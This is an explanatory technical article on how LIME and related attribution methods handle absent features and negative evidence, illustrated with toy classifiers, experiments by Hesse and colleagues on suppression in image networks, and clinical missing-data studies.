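# How local surrogate explanations treat absent features and negative evidence

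## What is a local surrogate explanation, and in what senses can a feature be absent?

A local surrogate explanation uses a simple model to explain one prediction of a machine-learning classifier, such as a spam filter's score for one email. A program makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output on each, and fits the simple model, usually a linear one, to those outputs. This model is called the surrogate, and people read it as the explanation. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). More than 21,000 papers had cited that paper by January 2025, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

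Most such explanations list things the input contains, such as words in a review or patches of a photograph. But a prediction can also depend on what the input lacks. A doctor may doubt measles because the patient has no rash, and a classifier can likewise give a higher score because a word or symptom is missing. Some explanation methods cannot include the missing feature, some give it full weight, and some discount it according to how common it is in the data. Researchers also use "absent" for several different things, which makes these methods harder to compare.

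### Scores and single predictions

A classifier takes an input x and computes a score f(x) for a class, for example "spam". In LIME the score is the probability that x belongs to the class, or just 0 or 1. If there are several classes, LIME explains each one's score separately. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that LIME computes its explanations from the probability. Users usually think of LIME as explaining a label. The difference matters for negative evidence because a word can lower a score from 0.95 to 0.80 without changing the label.

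Explaining one prediction at a time is useful partly because people act on single predictions (one patient, one loan), and partly because a description of the whole model is often too large for anyone to read. A single explanation can also expose a fault that overall accuracy hides. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but the explanation of one prediction gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects, which do not have these headers.

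A local surrogate explanation holds only near the input it explains. A feature can be decisive for one email and irrelevant to most others.

### How LIME works

Suppose a spam filter gives the email "Claim your prize at Friday's meeting" a score of 0.8 for spam. To explain the score, LIME first needs a description of the email that a person can read, because the filter itself may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words but mean nothing to a reader. LIME uses an interpretable representation, a vector of zeros and ones. For text, the vector has one entry for each distinct word, with 1 for "kept" and 0 for "deleted", so the email above becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). For an image, each entry stands for a superpixel, a contiguous patch of similar pixels, and a 0 means that LIME has greyed the patch out. For a table, LIME must first cut each numerical column into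 ranges, and it then gives each range its own entry, as Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) describe in *bLIMEy*.

LIME then samples altered copies of the email, 5,000 by default. For each copy, the default code for text, which Mardaoui and Garreau analysed, draws a number s at random between 1 and the number of distinct words, picks s of the words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. One copy might be "Claim your at Friday's", with the vector (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0).

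LIME then runs the classifier on each copy and records the score. It needs no other access, so it works on any classifier. For example, the filter might give the copy without "prize" and "meeting" a score of 0.4.

LIME gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, so that closer copies count for more. For text, this is the cosine distance, which measures the angle between two vectors, and Mardaoui and Garreau show that the weight then depends only on how many distinct words were deleted. With the default settings, their formula gives a copy of the six-word email a weight of about 0.94 after one deletion, 0.50 after three and 0.06 after five. A parameter called the kernel width controls how fast the weights fall, and *s-LIME* (2022) explains that a smaller width makes the explanation more local.

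The last computation is a regression. LIME fits a linear model with the zeros and ones as inputs and the recorded scores as targets. To keep the result short, Ribeiro and colleagues first choose K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the coefficients of those K by least squares. They write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

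L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², summed over all pairs (z, z′) in Z

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the explained input and ξ(x) its explanation;
- f is the classifier's score function;
- G is the family of candidate surrogates and g one member of it, here a linear model g(z′) = w · z′ with one coefficient in w for each entry of z′ (the default code adds an intercept);
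- z is an altered copy in the form that the classifier takes, z′ the same copy as zeros and ones, and Z the set of all such pairs;
- πₓ(z) is the weight of the copy, D the distance and σ the kernel width;
- L is the loss, the weighted sum of squared gaps between the classifier's score and the surrogate's;
- Ω(g) is the complexity penalty, which is zero if g has at most K nonzero coefficients and infinite otherwise.

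The user finally sees a list of signed coefficients. A coefficient is positive if keeping the word tends to raise the score among the sampled copies, and negative if keeping it tends to lower the score. If removing "prize" always lowers the filter's score by 0.5 and removing "meeting" always raises it by 0.1, LIME will report about +0.5 and −0.1 for these words.

Real classifiers are rarely this simple, and for them the surrogate's coefficients depend on the settings. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2 (the default is 0.25), and they know of no principled way to choose the width. A single negative coefficient is therefore weak evidence that the classifier counts the word against the class. Knab and colleagues also list instability among LIME's known problems, since repeated runs on the same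 input can give different results. The coefficients also do not add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) contrasts this limitation with SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide that difference among the features.

LIME is still in use. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) applies it to three image classifiers for lung cancer. The paper uses 1,000 altered copies and keeps the division into superpixels fixed, so that the three classifiers' maps can be compared patch by patch.

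### What "absent" can mean

The same email does not mention the recipient's name. Suppose that including the name would have lowered the spam score from 0.8 to 0.4. The missing name is then *absence evidence* for spam, meaning support for a prediction that comes from a feature the input lacks and whose presence would have lowered the score. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines the same relation for single neurons in an image network. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input reduces the neuron's activation. The paper reports that networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection use such absences.

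The word "meeting", by contrast, is in the email and lowers the spam score, which would be 0.9 without it. It is *opposing evidence*, a present feature that counts against the explained class. People confuse the two cases because the spam score drops wherever either "meeting" or the recipient's name occurs. But the name is missing from this email, which helps explain why the score is as high as 0.8, while the presence of "meeting" helps explain why it is no higher. One can check the effect of the missing name by adding it to the email, and the effect of "meeting" by deleting that word. The term *negative evidence* covers both cases.

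The LIME paper's opening illustration shows how easy it is to confuse an absent feature with negative evidence. A model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. The absence of fatigue therefore supports the other class, "no flu". The table of symptoms also encodes "no fatigue" as a property that the patient has, with its own coefficient. The minus sign on that coefficient means that the property counts against flu, and only the label shows that the symptom is missing.

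A feature can also be called absent because the explainer has *removed* it. When LIME deletes "prize" from a copy of the email and the score drops to 0.3, the email that the filter originally scored still contains the word, but much of the technical literature calls it absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, follow this usual practice. They choose a subset of features and call its members "present" and all other features "absent", even though the explained input may have all of them. The question "What does feature absence mean?" in their taxonomy is about how a method should simulate the lack of a feature.

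Covert, Lundberg and Lee note in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) that most models need a value for every feature, so an explainer has to substitute something for a feature it removes. The 26 removal-based methods they describe use substitutes that include zeros, grey pixels, blurring and random draws from the data. According to *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), the right substitute depends on the domain and the purpose of the explanation. This seems sensible, but it means that readers of an explanation also have to find out which substitute was used.

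Each substitute can disturb the classifier differently. Deleting "is" from "This movie is great" leaves "This movie great", an example from *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), and a model may behave erratically on a sentence unlike anything in its training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how blanking parts of the input can by itself push a model towards certain classes, although many methods assume that removal is neutral. Covert and colleagues point out that a model can learn to treat zero as "value missing" if its training included missing values. An ordinary model has had no such training and treats zero as a real value, which for a yes-or-no feature means "no". If the explainer deletes "prize" from an email, a filter that only registers which words occur receives the same input as if the email had never contained the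 word. Removal was meant to simulate not knowing whether the feature is present, but it in effect tells the classifier that the feature is absent.

In medical data, a feature can also be absent because nobody measured it. A record with no entry for rash differs from a record of "no rash". *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) deals with patients who are missing a whole type of data. The prediction model still needs some input in its place, and an attribution method will generally credit part of the prediction to this filler, which the paper calls phantom attribution.

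### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the classifier computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

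Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not measure its faithfulness, and neither does checking whether it helps them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the model reached its answer.

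A more direct measure of a surrogate is its *fidelity*, or how closely its outputs match the classifier's. LIME's loss L measures fidelity locally. A small loss shows a good match on the sampled copies, weighted towards the nearest ones, but the match may not hold on inputs that the sampler never produces. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on product reviews with two kinds of classifier simple enough to inspect, decision trees and sparse logistic regression, which they restricted to at most ten features for any one review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the features that the classifiers used. This is good evidence that LIME finds relevant features, at least in simple models. It does not test the coefficients, because recall counts a feature as found even if its sign or size is wrong.

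With large models, nobody has the true list of features, so researchers use indirect tests. The most common is the *deletion test*: remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and measure how far the prediction changes. Because this test also removes features, it has the same problems described above. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will ever be strictly faithful, since an approximation always loses something. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

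### Two small classifiers

When a classifier is a formula short enough to read, we can compare an explanation directly with the computation, so indirect tests are unnecessary. Two such classifiers are enough to show how the methods differ.

Classifier 1 is linear and has three yes-or-no features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent:

f = 0.5 + 0.4 x₁ − 0.6 x₂ − 0.3 x₃

In its data, x₁ and x₃ each occur in 50% of cases and x₂ in 2%. The explained input has x₁ and lacks the other two, so its score is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, the highest the formula can give. The lowest is −0.4, so these scores are not probabilities.

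Classifier 2 is a logical rule that outputs 1 when feature B is present and feature A is absent, and 0 otherwise. A door lock that opens for a valid card unless the card is on a blocklist follows the same rule. B occurs in 50% of the data and A in 10%, independently of each other, so the output is 1 for 45% of the data. The input being explained has B but not A, so the classifier outputs 1.

The table gives, for each feature, the effect of changing that feature alone in the explained input.

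| Classifier | Feature | Share of data with the feature | In the explained input? | Score as it is | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 50% | yes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | x₂ | 2% | no | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | x₃ | 50% | no | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | A | 10% | no | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 50% | yes | 1 | 0 |

Adding x₂, x₃ or A would lower the score, so the lack of each is absence evidence. Neither input contains opposing evidence, since the features present, x₁ and B, both raise the score.

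## Do classifiers use the absence of something as evidence?

The two small classifiers depend on absent features by design. Trained networks can learn the same dependence. The most systematic evidence comes from Hesse and colleagues, who found that particular image content suppresses most units in the last layers of three standard image classifiers. It is less clear how often this suppression decides a prediction, and the evidence from text and tabular data is more limited.

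### How a network encodes an absence

A neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of activations from the layer before it. In many image networks a function called ReLU then sets negative results to zero. Hesse and colleagues call an absence *encoded* when adding the concept lowers a neuron's activation:

f_j([x, C = 1]) < f_j([x, C = 0])

Here f_j is the activation of neuron j, x is the rest of the input, and C is 1 if the concept is in the input and 0 if it is not. A concept can be any family of patterns with the same effect on the neuron, such as pictures of dog snouts. The definition also applies to the network's outputs, including class scores. It is local because a snout may suppress the neuron in one photograph and have no effect in another.

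To encode the absence of a concept, a neuron needs a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and a source of positive activation. Without the positive activation, it would stay at zero whether or not the concept was present. The source can be another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a constant bias. Classifier 2 fits this construction exactly, because ReLU(B − A) equals 1 when B is present without A and 0 for the other three combinations. In Classifier 1, the constant 0.5 and x₁ supply the positive activation, and x₂ and x₃ have the negative weights.

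In a standard model of motion vision in the fruit fly, a neuron subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, so it responds to rightward motion only when leftward motion is absent. This helps the fly tell ordinary movement from an approaching predator, whose growing outline moves in several directions at once.

Hesse and colleagues then checked whether training produces the same arrangement. They generated 20,000 small images with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels each, and added one green pixel to half of them. A two-layer network learned to separate the two classes. Its output for "no green pixel" gave a positive weight to a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative weight to one that responded to green. (A channel is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the image.) Adding a green pixel to images of this class lowered this output from 0.22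 to −0.11 on average.

Training did not always converge, so the paper reports the best of five runs, which is enough to show that a network can learn an encoded absence. The other output, for "green pixel", also learned to respond negatively to the non-green pixels, although they carry no information about the class, so a network can also encode an absence that is useless for its task.

### Why attribution on the explained input misses the absence

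An attribution method gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to a score. Hesse and colleagues mostly used Integrated Gradients, which compares the input x with a baseline b, here a black image:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient of the score with respect to xᵢ on the straight line from b to x)

In an image without a green pixel, every green value is zero, as it is in the black baseline. The first factor is therefore zero, and so is the attribution, however strongly the network responds to green. For the "no green pixel" output on such an image, the method highlighted the red and blue pixels. These pixels do supply the positive activation, so the explanation is correct about them, but it omits the absence of green, which is the only thing that separates the classes. LIME has a similar limitation on images, because its features are patches of the explained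 image.

The proposed remedy is *non-target attribution*, which keeps the class score and changes the input. To explain class t, the method computes the attribution of t's score on images from other classes. Some of those images contain the concepts that images of t lack, and a concept that suppresses t should receive a negative attribution there. In the toy example, applying this method to the "no green pixel" output on an image with a green pixel gave that pixel a clear negative attribution.

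The choice of other inputs matters, as Classifier 2 shows. It outputs 0 for 55% of its data, but deleting A changes that output only in the 5% of the data where B is also present. So only one in eleven inputs of the other class reveals A's role, and a user who tried two or three could easily miss it.

Non-target attribution is also more general than a local explanation, because it finds concepts that suppress a class somewhere in the data. To learn whether a particular prediction depends on such an absence, a user still has to add the concept to that input and rerun the classifier. This check is also useful because attributions are noisy, and Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative value does not by itself prove that the network encodes an absence.

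Their second technique is to search for the image content that gives a neuron its lowest activation. Researchers often look for the content that activates a neuron most strongly, but that content contains as little as possible of whatever suppresses the neuron. The search has to use the value before ReLU, because ReLU turns every negative value into zero.

### Suppression in ImageNet classifiers

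The main experiment used this second technique on three networks trained on ImageNet: the convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each unit in the last layer before the classification step, the experiment used the 100 images that activated it most. A patch of 48 × 48 pixels was pasted into a random corner of each image, and the activation was measured again. The table gives the averages over all units.

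| Network | No patch | Random patch | Unit's least-activating patch | Unit's most-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The random patches are the control, since pasting any patch into a photograph disturbs the image and covers part of it. In VGG19, a random patch lowered the average by 0.30 and a least-activating patch lowered it by 2.04. The effect in the transformer is smaller, and its numbers are not comparable with the others because the transformer required a different measure, the lowest activation at any position in the image.

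The least-activating patches had a statistically significant effect compared with random patches for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. High counts are partly to be expected, because a unit with both positive and negative weights will usually have some content that suppresses it, and the researchers chose each patch for the low activation it gave that same unit. The counts show that suppression is widespread, but not whether it affects the network's answers.

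In a further experiment on ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues took every validation image that the network classified correctly, found the most important channel, and pasted that channel's eight least-activating patches along the border of the image. The predicted class changed for 84% of the images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch cut from a photograph of another dog breed also adds direct evidence for that breed. They therefore repeated the test but prevented any neuron from rising above its activation in the original image, so that the patches could only suppress activations. The prediction then changed for 8.2% of the images, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

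The second pair of numbers is the better estimate of the effect of suppression alone, and it is far smaller than the first. It may be too low, since the patches came from only one channel per image. Even so, most of the 84% cannot count as evidence that classifiers use absences.

In the paper's examples, a channel that matters for one class responds to that class and is suppressed by a similar one. One channel responds to Border Collies and is suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This would make sense for telling similar breeds apart, because a Border Collie with its snout hidden is easier to recognise if nothing in the picture looks like a Leonberger. However, the paper illustrates the pattern with three channels, and the authors picked three of eight candidate patches by hand to make each picture easier to read. They did not measure how common the pattern is.

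All these tests only approximate the definition, which requires adding a concept while everything else stays the same. In a photograph, new content always replaces something. The toy images and a set of skin-lesion images allowed a comparison between pasted patches and insertions that followed the way the data had been made. In the toy images, both methods lowered the average activation to −0.11. In the skin images, it fell from −0.06 to −0.98 with pasted patches and to −0.73 with the more careful insertion, so pasting somewhat overstated the effect.

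### A shortcut that survived its removal

In the ISIC collection of skin-lesion images, benign lesions often appear with colourful patches, and a classifier can learn to rely on the patch instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this flaw by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and none of the malignant ones, then trained a network in three ways.

The first was ordinary training. The second added a known remedy, a penalty on the attribution that the patch receives for the correct class. Since only benign images had patches, this penalised the benign output alone. The third way divided the penalty between both outputs:

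presence debiasing: loss = L₀ + 2λ · a(benign)

presence and absence debiasing: loss = L₀ + λ · [a(benign) + a(malignant)]

L₀ is the ordinary classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term a(c) is the size of the attribution for output c inside the patch, divided by the patch's area. a(malignant) is a non-target attribution because it explains the malignant output on a benign image.

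The table shows the average accuracy over benign and malignant images in five runs. For comparison, a network trained and tested on images without patches scored 0.81.

| Training | Patches on benign images, as in training | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

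Presence debiasing did not solve the problem, although it seems to have nearly done so on images without patches. When the malignant images had patches, this network recognised only 17% of them (last column). The predicted class depends on which output is larger, and the penalty restricted only one of them. The network could still lower its malignant output whenever it detected a patch, which made the lack of a patch evidence of cancer. The attribution maps are consistent with this reading, since the patch on a benign image had a negative attribution for the malignant output.

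Penalising both outputs raised the network's accuracy on malignant images with patches from 17% to 43%. The network still used the patches, though less than before. If it had ignored them, it should have done about equally well wherever they appeared, but its score dropped to 0.59 when they were moved to the malignant images. Hesse and colleagues conclude from the score of 0.81 without patches that their method successfully removes the bias, which seems too strong.

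A repeat of the experiment put the bias in only half of the training samples. With patches on the malignant images, accuracy was 0.41, 0.46 and 0.64 under the three kinds of training. For a vision transformer it was 0.16, 0.56 and 0.60, so the added penalty on the malignant output also raised accuracy there, but only slightly.

The second attribution also roughly doubled the computation in the skin-lesion experiment, and the computation grows with the number of classes. To reduce it for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the experiment explained each channel only on the images from which its ten least-activating patches came. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 on random images. The shortcut does find suppression, but the high value for random images means a user would have to sort through a lot of noise.

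### Tables and text

Hesse and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They suggest that networks for tabular data may have less need for such detectors, because an absence can already appear in a table as an ordinary value, such as a 0 in the "fever" column.

Models trained on hospital records do use missing values as evidence. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, predicted deaths in a coronary care unit from laboratory tests. Doctors order some tests only when they suspect something serious, so a missing result can be reassuring. A logistic regression that filled the gaps with average values had a log loss of 0.579 (log loss penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better). Adding columns that recorded which tests were missing reduced the loss to 0.518. Nothing else about the model changed, so this is unusually clear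 evidence that a classifier used absences. However, a missing test result doesn't necessarily mean that the patient didn't have the condition.

A number can also encode an absence. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes records that use −1 for a lactate test that nobody ordered. The lactate column then contains both blood test results and doctors' decisions not to test. When an explanation gives weight to "lactate" for a patient who wasn't tested, that weight belongs to the missing order.

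Some explanations of tabular models do show absent features. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection* (2026) plots a SHAP score for each permission, whether or not the app requests it. The scores for unrequested permissions are weaker evidence than the hospital comparison because their size depends on the reference as well as the classifier.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from text. It traces how a small language model, Pythia-70m, chooses between singular and plural verbs. One internal feature favours singular verbs by default, and a plural noun suppresses it, so the model produces a singular verb partly because no plural noun has appeared. This is the same arrangement as in the image networks, where a concept cancels a constant push in one direction, but the finding covers only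 one grammatical choice in one model.

Larger language models can be poor at using absences. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that they often fail to detect that text is missing from a document. The paper's tentative explanation is that a model's attention can act on words that are present but has nothing to act on where words are missing. If so, marking the gap with a placeholder should help.

Kobayashi and colleagues tried something similar with the hospital data and four sizes of the Qwen-3 language model. Writing "Not measured" beside a missing test, instead of omitting it, made almost no difference on average. For the model with 14 billion parameters, the log loss was 0.534 with the placeholder and 0.533 without it. Asking the model to work out why tests were missing raised the loss to 0.568. The loss fell to 0.426 only when the prompt stated that a missing test meant the doctor considered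 the patient stable. Some of this gain could come from lower risk estimates for everybody, if the estimates had been too high. But the patients whose predictions improved tended to be those for whom the extra columns had helped the logistic regression, which suggests that the model used the absences once it was told what they meant.

Audits of text classifiers can overlook this kind of dependence. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts by pairing each cue, such as a word, with a label and testing whether the classifier predicts that label more often when the cue is present. The test is one-sided, so a cue that makes its paired label less likely does not pass. With two labels, such a cue can still be detected under the other label, since a word that counts against "spam" counts in favour of "not spam". With many labels, a word that rules out one label may raise the probability of each of the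 others too little for the test to detect.

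## What happens to missing words and image regions in a LIME explanation?

LIME explains a prediction about a text or an image by switching off parts of the input. It does not add words or objects, so a word that is not in the document has no coefficient in the explanation, even if adding it would reverse the prediction. The same is generally true of an object that is not in the photograph.

Switching off words or image regions creates a separate problem for LIME, because a classifier can react to the resulting gaps in sentences and flat patches in images as well as to the loss of content. Researchers have found better ways to fill the gaps, but these do not give a coefficient to a word that was absent from the original text.

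### Why an absent word has no coefficient

The email "Claim your prize at Friday's meeting" has six distinct words, so its LIME explanation has at most six coefficients. The recipient's name gets no coefficient because it isn't in the email, even though including it would have lowered the spam score from 0.8 to 0.4. Ribeiro and colleagues build each altered copy from a fraction of the nonzero entries in the original vector, so a copy of a text contains some of the original words and no others. Mardaoui and Garreau therefore leave all other words out of their analysis, however many the classifier knows.

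Adding a column for the name to the regression would not help. The column would be zero for all 5,000 copies, so any coefficient would fit the scores equally well. LIME's default code uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty for large coefficients, and this penalty would set the name's coefficient to zero. That coefficient would reflect only the lack of data about the name.

A larger sample would not help either. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, and there is one such value for each distinct word in the document, plus the intercept. More copies make these values more stable but add no words to the list. (The theorem is too weak to show that 5,000 copies are enough, since the number it requires contains a factor of about 10⁶⁹ at the default kernel width. The evidence for 5,000 comes from their experiments.)

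Apart from sampling noise, LIME gives the same explanation for any two classifiers that produce the same outputs on every shortened version of the document, even if their outputs differ completely when someone adds a word.

### Three rules and their explanations

To illustrate this with numbers, suppose the two small classifiers use words as features, and the explained document also contains words that they ignore.

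Classifier 1 computes 0.5 + 0.4 x₁ − 0.6 x₂ − 0.3 x₃, and the document contains only x₁. Copies with x₁ score 0.9 and copies without it score 0.5, so LIME reports a coefficient of 0.4 for x₁ and an intercept of 0.5. It reports nothing for x₂ or x₃, even though x₂ has the largest effect of the three words. Adding x₂ would lower the score by 0.6, which is more than the 0.4 lost by deleting x₁.

Classifier 2 outputs 1 when B is present and A is absent. The document contains B and lacks A, so the output is 1 for copies with B and 0 for the rest. LIME gives B a coefficient of 1 and omits A. For the door lock that follows this rule, the explanation would be "valid card" and would omit the blocklist.

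The extreme case is a classifier that outputs 1 whenever the word A is absent and 0 otherwise. If the document lacks A, so does every perturbed copy, and all the copies score 1. The surrogate then has an intercept of 1 and coefficients of zero, so the explanation doesn't show that the prediction depends on A's absence. LIME would give the same explanation for a classifier that always outputs 1.

If the document does contain A, the same rule gives a score of 0, and deleting A raises it to 1. LIME then assigns −1 to A, so the word appears as opposing evidence. The next table compares the four cases.

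| Rule | Relevant words in the document | Score | Intercept | Coefficients | Relevant words without a coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | x₁ | 0.9 | 0.5 | x₁: 0.4 | x₂, x₃ |
| Classifier 2 | B | 1 | 0 | B: 1 | A |
| "A is absent" | none | 1 | 1 | all zero | A |
| "A is absent" | A | 0 | 1 | A: −1 | none |

A user could therefore discover the rule by explaining a document that contains A, much as Hesse and colleagues explained a class score on images from other classes. But the user would first have to find such a document, which is hard if A is rare and nobody suspects it matters.

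Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful an explanation is on the sampled copies and showing this estimate to users. In all four cases, the surrogate matches the classifier on every copy, so users would see a perfect estimate and get no warning.

### What the theory guarantees for text

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME gives meaningful explanations for two kinds of simple text classifier, linear models and decision trees that check which words are present. Both results concern words in the document.

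For the trees, the basic building block is a rule that outputs 1 if p particular words are all present. Let αₚ be the average, over LIME's copies, of the copy's weight if p given words all remain and zero otherwise. Their formulas then imply:

coefficient of a word in the rule − coefficient of any other word = (αₚ − αₚ₊₁) / (α₁ − α₂)

For a long document and a very wide kernel, αₚ is close to 1/(p + 1). Each word in a p-word rule has a coefficient of about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)), and words outside the rule have coefficients close to zero. The coefficient is therefore about 1 for the word in a one-word rule, 0.5 for each word in a two-word rule and 0.3 for each word in a three-word rule.

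More complicated trees are sums of such rules, and LIME's explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau use a tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Writing z for each word's entry, 1 if kept and 0 if deleted, the tree is:

z(food) + (1 − z(food)) · z(about) · z(everything)

The factor 1 − z(food) represents the branch the tree takes when "food" is missing. Multiplying out gives a one-word rule, plus a two-word rule, minus a three-word rule. With the approximate values above, "food" gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. Mardaoui and Garreau also computed the exact predictions for the default kernel width and compared them with 100 runs of LIME on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words. The runs agreed with the predictions, and the word nearest the root of the tree had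 the largest coefficient.

For a review without "food", the factor 1 − z(food) equals 1 in every copy and drops out. LIME gives about 0.5 each to "about" and "everything", so the reader cannot tell that the tree also checks for "food". This does little harm here, because adding "food" would leave the output at 1. In Classifier 2, the tree (1 − z(A)) · z(B), the factor for A drops out in the same way, but adding A would change the output.

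If a document contains both A and B, the factor stays. Classifier 2 then outputs 0, and with a very wide kernel the formula gives about −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. B gets a positive coefficient even though deleting it alone changes nothing, because B decides the output in copies that have lost A. At the default width these copies count for less, and in a long document the values are about −0.63 for A and +0.37 for B. So LIME can represent a branch that depends on a word being absent, provided that the original document contains the word and LIME can delete it.

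The linear models in the paper use TF-IDF values. The TF-IDF value of a word is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in the rest of the collection, and the version in the paper rescales each document's values so that their squares add up to 1. If the classifier gives the word a weight λ, then:

LIME coefficient ≈ 1.36 × λ × TF-IDF value of the word in the document

The factor exceeds 1 because, when LIME deletes some words, rescaling raises the TF-IDF values of those that remain. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and a document in which no single word dominates, but the formula also matched 100 runs at the default width. An absent word has a TF-IDF value of zero, so the product is zero however large the word's weight is in the classifier.

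### Missing objects and empty regions in images

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, carried out the same kind of analysis for images. The image version of the code makes 1,000 copies by default and decides by a virtual coin toss whether to keep each superpixel. It replaces a switched-off superpixel with the average colour of that superpixel, unless the user chooses a fixed colour such as black. For a classifier that is linear in the pixel values, the coefficient of superpixel j is:

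βⱼ = Σ λᵤ · (xᵤ − rᵤ), summed over the pixels u in the superpixel

Here λᵤ is the classifier's weight for the pixel, xᵤ is its value in the image, and rᵤ is its value after replacement.

A pixel that already has the replacement value contributes nothing to the explanation. Garreau and Mardaoui show this with a handwritten digit on a black background and black as the replacement. One superpixel lay where the classifier had high weights, but the superpixel was already black, so its coefficient was zero. An empty area can still be important in this task, because a handwritten 3 differs from an 8 mainly in lacking ink on the left. A linear classifier could detect a 3 partly through negative weights there, but LIME with black replacement would leave the missing ink out of the explanation.

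White replacement would give a different result, because "switching off" the empty area would fill it with ink. The score for 3 would fall, so LIME would give the empty area a positive coefficient. This exception to the rule that image LIME cannot credit an absence depends entirely on the replacement colour. The user would see a highlighted patch of background and would have to work out that it supported the prediction because it was empty.

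Replacing a superpixel with its average colour, which is the default, can also hide its influence on the classifier. If the superpixel has the same colour throughout, the replacement leaves the image unchanged. Even if its colours vary, the output of a linear classifier that gives all its pixels the same weight stays the same, because deviations from an average add up to zero. If a linear classifier responds only to the average brightness of each region, LIME would therefore give every region a coefficient of zero.

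Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a shape detector, which outputs 1 if a fixed set of pixels are all brighter than some threshold. If the shape is in the image and lies within one superpixel, LIME gives that superpixel a coefficient of 1 and all others zero. If part of the shape is dark in the image, every coefficient is zero. LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so in that case the opposite classifier, which outputs 1 when the shape is missing, also gets only zero coefficients and an intercept of 1. Its explanation is empty, like the one for "A is absent".

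The result for missing shapes assumes that the replacement colour does not itself light up the shape. The average colour can do so if the shape's pixels are dark and their surroundings are bright. LIME then accidentally adds the missing shape when it is meant to remove something else.

Integrated Gradients, the attribution method that failed to detect the absence of a green pixel, has much in common with image LIME. Garreau and Mardaoui summed its attributions within each superpixel and compared the five highest superpixels with LIME's. The agreement was 0.99 for a very simple network and 0.35 for the larger InceptionV3, where 1 means the same five superpixels and a random choice scores about 0.05. For nearly linear models, both methods therefore give zero to regions that already match the baseline. For a large network, an agreement of 0.35 is too low to assume that they fail on the same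 images.

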